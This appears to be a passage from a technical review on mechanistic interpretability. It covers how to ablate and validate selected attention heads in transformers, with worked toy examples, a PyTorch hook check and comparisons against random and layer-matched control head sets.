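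Only about 8 of the study's 15 combinations of model and computation family received the full transfer test. Each family has just 25 questions with fixed wording, and the head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The study gives several examples in which necessity, decodability and repair together would have suggested the wrong role for a head, but it does not prove that heads never carry portable operations.

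### When the measurement cannot register the ablation

A head can also contain the right information without the measured behaviour depending on it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports such a case in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention weights recover known pairs of regulating and regulated genes. The best five heads scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on AUROC, the probability that a true pair ranks above a false one, while the average head scored 0.58.

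Kendiukhov then removed the top-ranked heads and measured how well attention predicts which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene. The score was 0.704 before any heads were removed, 0.704 without the top 5 and 0.701 without the top 50. Neither removal had a statistically significant effect. Removing 20 random heads significantly lowered the score to 0.697, but removing 50 random heads did not lower it significantly. Kendiukhov interprets these results as a sign that the signal is spread redundantly across the network.

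A less interesting explanation, that the program read the score from layer 13, also fits the numbers. The score comes from the ablated model's attention weights, not its predictions, and the baseline of 0.704 equals the score for layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance as the main layer. Removing heads in later layers could not change a score read from layer 13, whatever those heads do. This would explain why removing all 18 heads of layer 14 left the score exactly at baseline. It would also explain why disabling the MLPs of layers 13 to 15 left it there, since the MLP in layer 13 runs after that layer's attention.

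Another of Kendiukhov's checks supports this. Flattening the attention of top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as flattening the same number of random heads. So the earlier result is weak evidence that the model can do without these heads. Kendiukhov also acknowledges having no decisive positive control to show that the procedure can recover known causal regulation. Before any test of necessity, it helps to confirm that the model computes the measured quantity after the ablated heads.

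### Why a successful edit does not locate a mechanism

Work on stored facts first made the gap between editability and the other claims prominent. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared two measurements for 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. The first, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer recall the fact, restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The second was the success of ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

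The correlation between tracing results and edit success was -0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. It should have been positive if facts were easiest to edit where the model stores them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason may be that the edits nearly always worked, with average success above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. It also makes edit success poor evidence of location, since an edit can succeed at almost any layer. In a variant called Fact Forcing, which trains the edit to restore the right answer from a noised subject, tracing results did relate to edit success. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

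In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism by which an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value, $h_1$, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

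Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output of the run on 5, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. Because the two runs differ in $h_1$, the patch changes $h_2$ to a value it never normally takes.

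They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. In the task, one person gives something to another, and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. This patching removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer strengthened that preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can reach the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also showed that edits like ROME's can work through dormant pathways, which would explain why such edits succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

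In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Some of them had developed distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that finds such directions by training. Their reply raised three main objections.

They argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, they keep only the part of $h_3$ that can reach the output, and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 only because they leave that part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as is usual, patching gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of exactly 5. The suspicious direction also passes the test this way, because the toy network has only one output, so this example can't show whether the test works. They are still right that a direction a model really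 uses can have a part that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The trained direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, so they consider the search a failure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component needn't flip the answer by itself, since three components of that strength would flip it together. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiment on facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others.

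Their own search in GPT-2 shows that testing heads one at a time can miss effects that heads have together. No single head in the relevant layer carried the position of the names well enough to change any answers. The two most important heads together changed fewer than 20% of answers, while the output of the layer's whole attention block changed about 48%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation, but an edit gate has even more freedom than the patches in this dispute. A patch can activate a dormant direction only by using variation from another prompt, while an edit gate adds a trained offset that can push a head's output along that direction directly. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the direction, even if the head never writes along it without the edit.

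More recently, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) traced much of the problem to the training objective. They compared trained directions with patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with the usual cross-entropy loss moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Cross-entropy rewards ever larger effects. When they retrained the directions just before the output to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Inside the networks, directions trained with cross-entropy also produced effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

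They explain that, for small changes, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if other parts move the answer the opposite way. They studied directions, not gates, but the heads of one layer are also separate parts before the output projection. If patching four heads individually moves the answer by 3, 2, -1 and -2 nats, patching all four together moves it by 2 nats, while a mask that picks only the first two moves it by 5. A loss that rewards a larger shift favours that mask, although the model's own difference between the two runs shifts the answer by only 2 nats. Anyone reporting a patching mask should therefore also report the effect of patching every head in the same layers.

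## Ablating the selected heads correctly

Ablation is the usual test of whether a model needs its selected heads. It requires deciding where in the layer to ablate, what to replace the head with, what to measure, and whether to ablate in the full model or in the one with its gates applied. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce a precise number that is mostly irrelevant to whether the model needs those heads.

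### Where to cut

Heads have to be ablated before the output projection, because the projection mixes them. Huang measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model reads four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in two ways, by zeroing its slice of the projection's input and by zeroing the slice at the same position in the layer's output, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of effects correlated at r = 0.057, so the effects of ablating after the projection barely predicted the effects of ablating before it. The two methods also had none of their five most important heads in common. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again didn't overlap.

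Ablating a slice of the projection's output instead of its input is an easy mistake to miss because the code still runs. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads with 64 coordinates each form a 768-coordinate input to the projection, and the output also has 768 coordinates, so the same slice of 64 can be taken from either. Ablating the wrong slice also changes the model's predictions, as a correct ablation would.

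Before the experiments start, Huang's code checks that the right cut zeroes the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and leaves every other coordinate unchanged, and that removing the cut restores the original output exactly. It also checks that the wrong cut changes the predictions without changing the projection's input. For GPT-2 small in PyTorch, the checks on the right cut take a few lines and use a pre-hook, a function that PyTorch runs on a module's input just before the module itself.

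```python
proj = model.eval().transformer.h[layer].attn.c_proj  # output projection
cols = slice(head * 64, (head + 1) * 64)
seen = []

def ablate(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[..., cols] = 0
    return (z,)

def record(module, args):
    seen.append(args[0].clone())

def run(*hooks):
    handles = [proj.register_forward_pre_hook(h) for h in hooks]
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(ids).logits
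    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
    return logits

before = run(record)
run(ablate, record)
after = run(record)
clean, cut = seen[0], seen[1]

assert (cut[..., cols] == 0).all()        # the head's slice is zero
cut[..., cols] = clean[..., cols]
assert torch.equal(cut, clean)            # nothing else changed
assert torch.equal(before, after)         # removing the hook restores the model
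```

A program that cuts after the projection fails the first assertion, because the projection's input still contains the head's normal output.

Two more checks are easy to run. First, ablating head $i$ should change the attention layer's output by $-z_i W_{O,i}$, the negative of that head's term in the sum. Second, if the heads were selected with output gates, setting one gate to 0 and all others to 1 should give the same predictions as ablating that head with the pre-hook. If it doesn't, the gating code and the ablation code locate or number the heads differently. The second check works for Causal Head Gating because Nam and colleagues place their gates directly before the output projection.

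### What to put in the head's place

Replacing a head's output can hurt the model's performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the input that the head's output carried. Spoofing adds false information, such as a name from another prompt, or a combination of signals that later layers never received in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model relies on the head's information.

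To reduce spoofing, the paper replaces the head's output with the constant vector that does the least damage, and finds this vector by gradient descent:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ L\big(M(x;\, z = a),\, M(x)\big) \big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction and $M(x; z = a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$. Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$ on the same data. The test used the recipient-naming task that Makelov and colleagues also studied in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If this method isolates deletion even roughly, most of the damage from ordinary ablations comes from spoofing.

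A disadvantage of the best constant is that it has to be fitted. Forty heads with 128 coordinates each give 5,120 trainable numbers, enough to memorise a few hundred examples, so the measurement needs held-out data. The loss should use the model's own predictions, because a constant fitted to the right answers could improve the model, as the offset in an edit gate does.

A later paper, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), examines how strong each ablation is. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the claimed fact. It places each replacement value on a scale where +1 is the component's normal value, -1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, zeroing it on the true statement lands at -4, far beyond a complete swap. Mean ablation can overshoot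 too. If the activation is 4.3 on the true statement and 4.1 on the false one, replacing the 4.3 with a dataset mean of 4 lands at -2. The strength of the same procedure therefore varies from example to example, without the experimenter having chosen it.

Zeroing can also rescale the whole prediction. Before computing its output scores, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, a step called LayerNorm. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where that head most raised the right answer's score. Zeroing the head shortened the final vector on all of these tokens, while mean ablation shortened it on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. Dividing by the resulting smaller number amplifies everything the other components wrote. For one head in the last layer, zeroing sometimes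 raised the right token's score even though the head itself had been raising that score.

No replacement is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to report at least two. Zero ablation belongs among them for ordinary output gates, because a closed gate multiplies the head's output by zero, which means training selected heads under the same intervention. Mean ablation is a useful second choice. If zeroing the selected heads does a lot of damage but replacing their outputs with their means does almost none, the heads' response to the particular question matters little, and the model either needs a constant from them or is disrupted by zeros. Huang ran only zero ablation and lists this as a limitation.

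### What to measure

Accuracy changes only when the model's top choice changes. GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower the score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where a large loss can show up in accuracy but a moderate one may not. If the right word's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.35 and the next most likely word has 0.10, accuracy stays the same, while the log-probability falls by 0.54 nats.

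The copying task had plenty of room for such changes. The model nearly always ranked the right word first, but gave it a mean log-probability of -0.83 nats, a typical probability of about 44%. Huang selected five heads using half of the examples and ablated them one at a time on the other half. Each ablation lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which divides its probability by about 1.5. This average doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together.

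Log-probability still changes when accuracy is at its floor, but the change can be hard to interpret. On the arithmetic questions, the mean log-probability of the right answer was -7.44 nats, or about 1 chance in 1,700. GPT-2 small couldn't do the sums to begin with, so an ablation that halves this probability hasn't removed any arithmetic ability. It may only have made numbers less likely. Arithmetic is therefore a weak control task for this model.

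One remedy is to measure the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a plausible wrong one in the same format. If the ablation makes both answers, say 12 and 13, less likely by the same factor, the gap stays the same. A good report also gives accuracy, because readers want to know whether the model's answers changed.

### The full model or the gated one

Suppose heads A and B can each perform the task alone. The loss falls by 1 if either gate is open and doesn't fall further if both are. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per open gate, the objective changes by $-1 + 0.1 = -0.9$ with one gate open and by $-1 + 0.2 = -0.8$ with both. The best solution therefore keeps only one head, say A.

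| Model | Heads removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gated (A open, B closed) | A | 1 |
| Full | A | 0 |
| Full | B | 0 |
| Full | A and B | 1 |

If the researchers ablate A in the gated model, they'll conclude that it is essential, but in the full model they'll conclude that it is useless. Both measurements are correct, because A is needed once B is gone, but the original model can lose A without harm. Only the full-model test measures whether the original model needs A, and even there, zero effect doesn't mean that A does nothing, as the last row shows. Removing the whole selected list doesn't help here, since the list contains only A.

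In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument to connections between components. If two connections are in an OR relation, meaning that either is enough, the smallest set that reproduces the model's behaviour contains just one of them. A trained mask with a sparsity penalty therefore tends to drop the other. They also show that it helps to work in reverse, starting from a run in which everything relevant is ablated and restoring one part at a time. In the toy case, restoring either A or B alone lowers the loss by 1, so the test detects both heads. This reverse test misses AND relations, in which two heads work only together. Restoring either head alone has no effect, while removing either one from the full model does as much damage as removing both.

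### How real models compensate

Ablating a head often harms a real model's performance less than the head's own contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer causes another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Researchers now call this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads. They computed how much a head's output directly raises the logit (score) of the correct next token, then ablated the head and measured how far the logit fell. If the direct contribution is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original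 contribution. They estimate that LayerNorm's rescaling may account for 30% of it.

The closest real counterpart to heads A and B is in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads that write the name changes the model's margin between the right and wrong name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the three main heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

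Their method for finding backups works with any list of selected heads. It ablates each remaining head twice, once in the full model and once in the model without the selected heads, and ranks the heads by how much larger their effect is in the second case. This ranking recovered the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.603 for ranking heads by ordinary single ablations. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the selected heads.

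Some apparent repair involves no backup. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already counteracting the head before it was removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's score and a later component subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Removing the head then lowers the score by 1.5 instead of 3, although no other component has replaced it. In this simple case, removing the later component after the head changes nothing, whereas removing B after A lowers the score by 1. The second ablation therefore shows whether there is a real backup.

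Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 small units in four models, most of them far smaller than a head. The contributions of 68 units changed nearly in proportion to the signal the researchers removed, and 52 of those 68 worked against the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven worked against the signal. They present this as a single explanation for self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda thought was unlikely to exist. However, Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and they chose the units because the units' outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

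Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured both kinds of compensation on the name task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most directly to the right name, and the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to choose had less to lower after the ablation, which accounted for 0.32 logits. The remaining heads and MLPs contributed another 0.51, and rescaling accounts for most of the rest.

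They also found that compensation shrinks with model size. At a direct loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered completely, while Pythia-12B ended up about 0.38 logits below its normal score. An ablation that shows no damage in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the corresponding heads could be removed from a larger model without damage.

Some selected sets have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the components that handle animacy, the difference between living and lifeless things. It reports that, with the selected connections removed, a second search found almost nothing that could do the task in any of the four models. The equivalent check for learned gates is to keep the selected heads ablated and retrain the gates on the others. In the toy case, B's gate would now open. If no new list of heads scores well, there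 is probably no compact backup, though the search could still miss one spread over many heads.

### Four tests for edit gates

Closing an edit gate and ablating its head are different interventions, but the phrase "ablating the selected heads" could mean either. Four tests are worth distinguishing.

| Test | If the effect is large | If there is little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Close one open gate and keep the other edits | The edited model uses this edit | Other edits cover for it, or it only helped on the training data |
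| Train an edit at a closed gate, then open it | This head is also a good place to edit | An edit here adds little to the existing ones |
| Ablate the head with no edits present | The original model needs the head for the task | The model doesn't need it, or has a backup |
| Fix the selected heads and refit their edits | These heads support a useful edit repeatedly | The first result depended on the particular edits found |

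The first test should close one gate or a few at a time. Closing all of them restores the original model by definition, so the drop in performance just equals the improvement from training.

The edit vector behind a closed gate has had little training. If the vector is still close to zero, opening the gate changes almost nothing, whatever the head's potential, so the researchers have to train it with the gate held open before they measure the effect. Even then, the new edit may add little because the 40 existing edits may already provide most of the available improvement. A fairer comparison replaces one of the selected edits with the new one.

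Only the third test measures whether the selected heads are necessary in the original model, and it requires every gate to be closed. If an edit is still active, the result depends on whether the code ablates the head before or after applying the edit. Setting $z$ to zero before the edit removes the head's output but leaves the offset $g_v v$ in place. Setting the edited output $z'$ to zero removes both, so the damage could come from losing the head or from losing the edit.

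Refitting is necessary because the first training run selected the heads and learned the vectors together. The researchers set the selected gates to 1 and the others to 0, start with new vectors, train without the sparsity penalty, and measure the improvement on held-out questions. Training on a second set of questions makes this test stronger.

Suppose the invented quiz model scored 60% before the edits and 72% after them. Closing one gate lowers the score to 70%, ablating the same head in the original model leaves it at 60%, and refitting all 40 edits brings it back to 71%. These results support the claim that the 40 heads are a good place to edit, but they are no evidence that the original model uses this particular head for quiz questions. If ablating all 40 heads together in the original model lowers the score to 45%, the model depends on something in the group, and some heads may back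 up others. Both this result and the refit still need to be compared with results from other sets of 40 heads.

### How the developers of Causal Head Gating tested their scores

Nam and colleagues checked CHG's three labels by ablation in four Llama 3 models, on maths problems, syntax questions and commonsense questions. They started from $G^+$, the gates trained with a pull toward 1. They sorted the heads by one of the three scores and switched their gates in that order, one after another, comparing the log-probability of the reference answer when the gates were at 0 and at 1. As predicted, the log-probability fell as they switched off facilitating heads, hardly changed for irrelevant ones, and rose for interfering ones until they ran out of heads that really interfered.

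This is useful evidence that the scores describe the gated model, but much of the result follows from how the gates were trained. Interfering heads are closed in $G^+$ because opening them raised the loss, so reopening them should raise it again. Switching off irrelevant heads moves the model toward $G^-$, the fit with a pull toward 0, where the model already worked well in training.

The result for facilitating heads is more informative because their score comes from $G^-$, while the test uses $G^+$, where more heads are open and a backup could have compensated for a closed head. In the toy case, A would be open in both fits and B only in $G^+$, so A would count as facilitating even though closing it in $G^+$ would not hurt performance. In the actual test, the log-probability fell, so at least some of the highest-scoring heads had no backup that could fully replace them.

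$G^+$ differs from the original model because its interfering heads are switched off. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or hurt depending on which other heads are active. A head that matters in $G^+$ may therefore matter more or less in the original model, where every gate is at 1.

They also don't describe a separate set of examples for this test, and reusing the training examples can make noise look like a causal effect. In the earlier invented case, about 326 gates opened by chance on 200 examples. Closing one of those gates would appear to lower the log-probability by 0.024 nats on average if measured on the same 200 examples, but the average change on new examples would be zero. A stronger test of the facilitating heads would set every gate to 1, remove those heads together, and measure the log-probability on examples not used in the training.

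## Comparing the selected heads with random and matched heads

In the invented quiz model, ablating all 40 selected heads lowered the score from 60% to 45%. To interpret that drop, the team also needs to ablate other sets of 40 heads. If most of those sets lower the score by 12 to 18 points, the gates haven't found unusually important heads, because the model gets that much worse after losing almost any 4% of its heads. If most sets lower the score by only 1 to 3 points, the model depends on the selected heads more than on others.

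### Building the control sets

A matched control set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. Matching by layer matters because removing heads from some layers does more damage than from others, whatever the task. The team draws the control heads at random from those the gates did not select, ablates them in the same way as the selected heads, and measures the effect on the same examples. If the team ablates the selected heads all at once, it must do the same with each control set.

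The team repeats this for $B$ control sets and counts how many of them, $k$, do at least as much damage as the selected heads. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the selection itself as one of the sets, so $p$ is never zero. The smallest possible $p$ is about 0.001 with 1,000 control sets and 0.048 with 20. A small $p$ means that sets chosen without regard to their effects rarely do as much damage as the selected set. $p$ is not the probability that the heads are unimportant, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

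The comparison needs held-out data. In the invented model described earlier, none of the 1,024 heads has a true effect, but the 40 with the largest measured effects would still average 0.046 nats on the 200 examples used to select them. Random sets of 40 would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Heads selected purely because of noise would therefore have a higher average than every control set, and the test would give the smallest possible p-value.

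Excluding selected heads from the controls leaves few possible control sets when the selection takes up much of a layer. If six of a layer's twelve heads are selected, the only possible control set is the other six, so all 1,000 draws return the same heads and $p$ is either 0.001 or 1. A random selection of six heads would get 0.001 about half the time. In such cases, the team should also draw controls from the whole layer, including the selected heads.

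The choice of pool has changed published results. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four circuits that other researchers had found in transformers. A circuit here is a set of connections between heads and MLPs that supposedly performs a task. They compared each circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size, and it passed if removing it did more damage than removing any one of at least 90 of them. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the circuit for completing Python documentation failed. That circuit may still be important, because if every connection in a circuit is essential, a random circuit that includes a few of them can do just as much damage.

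They also tested sufficiency by keeping only the circuit and measuring how closely it reproduced the full model's behaviour. Two circuits in GPT-2 small did this better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. A similar test with output gates keeps only the selected heads and compares the result with keeping the same number of random heads, then with larger random sets. The size at which random sets perform as well as the selected heads is easier to interpret than a p-value.

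### Five heads in GPT-2 small

In Huang's copying experiment, ablating the five selected heads one at a time raised the loss on held-out examples by an average of 0.412 nats. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five drawn from all 144 heads, and with 1,000 layer-matched sets that excluded the selected heads. Because the measure averages single-head effects, Huang needed to ablate each head only once and could compute the averages for all the control sets from the stored results. Testing joint ablation would require a new run for every set.

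| Effect, in nats | Selected heads | Average control set | Middle 90% of control sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, random controls | 0.412 | 0.029 | -0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Copying, layer-matched controls | 0.412 | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, random controls | 0.139 | 0.011 | -0.130 to 0.163 | 0.078 |
| The same difference in DistilGPT2, random controls | 0.492 | 0.023 | -0.159 to 0.222 | 0.001 |

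The 0.412 alone shows that the model's predictions on new examples depend on the selected heads. No random set did as much damage, so these heads also matter more than arbitrary ones. The random controls slightly understate the gap because about 16% of random sets of five contain at least one selected head, and the selected heads account for about half of the 0.029 average.

Three of the five heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. Position alone doesn't explain their effect. The layer-matched sets did more damage than the random ones, 0.051 nats against 0.029, but again none of the 1,000 came close to the selection. The comparison doesn't show whether all five heads matter, because one head with an effect of 2.06 nats and four with none would give the same average. A claim about one particular head needs its own comparison, with a correction for the number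 of heads tested.

So far, nothing shows that the selected heads are specific to copying. Huang subtracted the damage on arithmetic from the damage on copying, which left 0.139 nats. The damage on arithmetic was thus about 0.273 nats, two thirds of the damage on copying. The difference was at least as large for 77 of the 1,000 random sets, so $p = 78/1001 = 0.078$. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to report the result. The damage on copying was still greater for the selected heads than for either kind of control, with $p = 0.001$, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274.

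For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports a reproducible effect of the selected heads on copying, larger than that of matched heads. It does not support the claim that the heads are specific to copying, nor does it prove that they are general-purpose. DistilGPT2 passed the specificity test, but arithmetic is a weak control task because neither model can do it, and the specificity controls were not matched by layer.

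Selections often fail specificity tests in larger models too. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked heads separately for eight tasks that require finding facts in company filings. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ablating the top heads for one task also hurt performance on many of the other tasks. Testing only the original task could have made a shared group of retrieval heads look task-specific.

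If there are two selections, one for task A and one for task B, random sets can put the overlap in their effects on a scale. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a transfer ratio of this kind, with eight heads in each set:

$$\frac{Q_B(H_A) - Q_B(H_{\text{random}})}{Q_B(H_B) - Q_B(H_{\text{random}})}$$

Here $Q_B(H)$ is the effect on task B of intervening on the set $H$. Suppose this effect is 0.05 nats for random heads, 0.20 for the heads selected for task A, and 0.35 for the heads selected for task B. The ratio is then $(0.20 - 0.05)/(0.35 - 0.05) = 0.5$, so the heads selected for task A have half the above-random effect of task B's own heads. The denominator must be positive. The ratio doesn't measure how many heads or how much computation the two sets share.

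### Why one random set is not enough

Many papers compare the selected heads with a single random set. This comparison is reliable only if different random sets give similar results, and sometimes their results differ greatly.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They selected 100 heads with each of twelve methods, all based on attention rather than gates. In one test, they forced the heads' attention onto one of four pictures in a grid and measured how much more probable the right answer was when they chose the right picture than when they chose a wrong one. The difference was between -0.30 and 0.17 for the selected sets, while individual layer-matched random sets ranged from -0.34 to 0.84. No selected set did significantly better than its controls. Because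 the random sets varied so much, comparing against only one of them could have made the selected heads look either better or worse than random.

Their other test blocked the same heads from attending to the image, and the controls' effects hardly varied. The two best selections lowered the right answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126, after subtracting the drop on unrelated images. The 250 layer-matched random sets had an average effect of about zero. So in this model, a selection could have more effect than random heads when blocked but not when steered. The steering result comes from the very strong setting that earlier work used, and a small trial suggests that several selections do beat random heads at weaker settings.

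Testing several selections also requires more control sets. The Holm correction, which Kadir and Sonntag use for their twelve selections, multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 control sets, even a selection that beats all of them would have a corrected p-value of $12 \times 0.048 = 0.57$. With 250, it would be $12/251 = 0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A team that tries twelve values of $\lambda$ and tests each resulting list has the same problem.

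In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) found similar variation in models that process speech. Biasing the attention of 100 heads can make such a model describe whichever of six speakers the experimenter chooses. The success rates of five layer-matched random sets differed by 64 percentage points in one model, but by only 2.5 points in another. The comparison also depended on how the sets were matched. In the model Ultravox, both sets matched only on the range of layers beat eight of the ten matched on the exact number of heads in each layer.

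A confidence interval from resampling the test questions estimates how the result would change with other questions and the same heads. It doesn't capture this variation, which comes from which random heads the experimenter drew. Das therefore gives no such interval for comparisons between a selected set and a random one.

A single draw can also mislead in ablation experiments. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first reported a single matched control of 36.05% for Pythia 1B. Eight more draws averaged 8%, and the original was the highest of the nine. In OLMo 1B, all nine draws fell within about one percentage point of each other. According to the paper, one draw is adequate when the controls have little effect, but checking whether they do requires more than one draw.

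### Matching more than the layer

Some heads have much larger outputs than others in the same layer, so removing them disturbs the residual stream more, for reasons that can have little to do with the task. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large slices of the output projection. Much of the head's apparent importance may therefore come from the size of its output projection weights.

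Matching the control heads on every property can remove part of the effect under study. A head may need a large output to perform its function, for example, and controls with equally large outputs would hide that difference. A reasonable report gives the layer-matched result first and adds a comparison matched for output size, so readers can see whether the conclusion changes.

The team should not choose controls by how little damage ablating them does. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses a stricter method than most. It pairs each of eight selected heads with a control from the same layer and key-value group (heads that share keys and values), choosing the control by attention patterns and output size, without using ablation results. On 256 separate prompts, ablating the selected heads had a much larger effect than ablating the controls.

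Another kind of control removes heads whose loss should cause general damage. Kadir and Sonntag tested whole layers, random sets of 200 or 400 heads, and heads that send most of their attention to uninformative tokens. None of these scored above 0.025 on their measure of necessity, compared with about 0.125 for the best selection, so general damage alone does not produce a high score. Accuracy on one task would not pass this check, because removing enough of the model always lowers it.

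The right pool to draw control heads from also depends on the claim. In the speech models, Das found that 66 to 74 of the 100 selected heads also appeared in a list made from a text-only model, and that these shared heads reproduced almost all of the steering. Random subsets of the same size, drawn from within the selected 100, did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that the shared heads work because the two models share them. Finding this out required controls from within the selection.

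### Refitting the edit at other heads

To test whether edit gates found unusually good places to edit, the team has to refit the edit at matched sets of 40 heads, using the same examples, number of steps and learning-rate tuning as for the selected heads, and compare the improvements on held-out questions. Ablating random heads can't answer this question. Each control set requires a training run, and with only 19 control sets the p-value can't be below 0.05.

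Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* how much this control can change a conclusion. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. This way of choosing heads and their first edit both came from an existing method, inference-time intervention (ITI).

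The ITI edit adds a fixed vector to each chosen head, pointing from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. The edited model wrote answers, fine-tuned language models graded them for truthfulness and informativeness, and the model's score was the product of the two average grades. The edit was also applied at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the probe-chosen heads gave far higher scores, with $p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, while editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect. With 16 control sets, the counting formula can't give a p-value below 0.059, so the tiny reported value relies on assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Even so, most readers would have taken this result as good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

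ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. Where a probe can't separate true from false answers, the difference between their average activations is mostly noise, so the edit fails, though a better edit at the same head might have worked.

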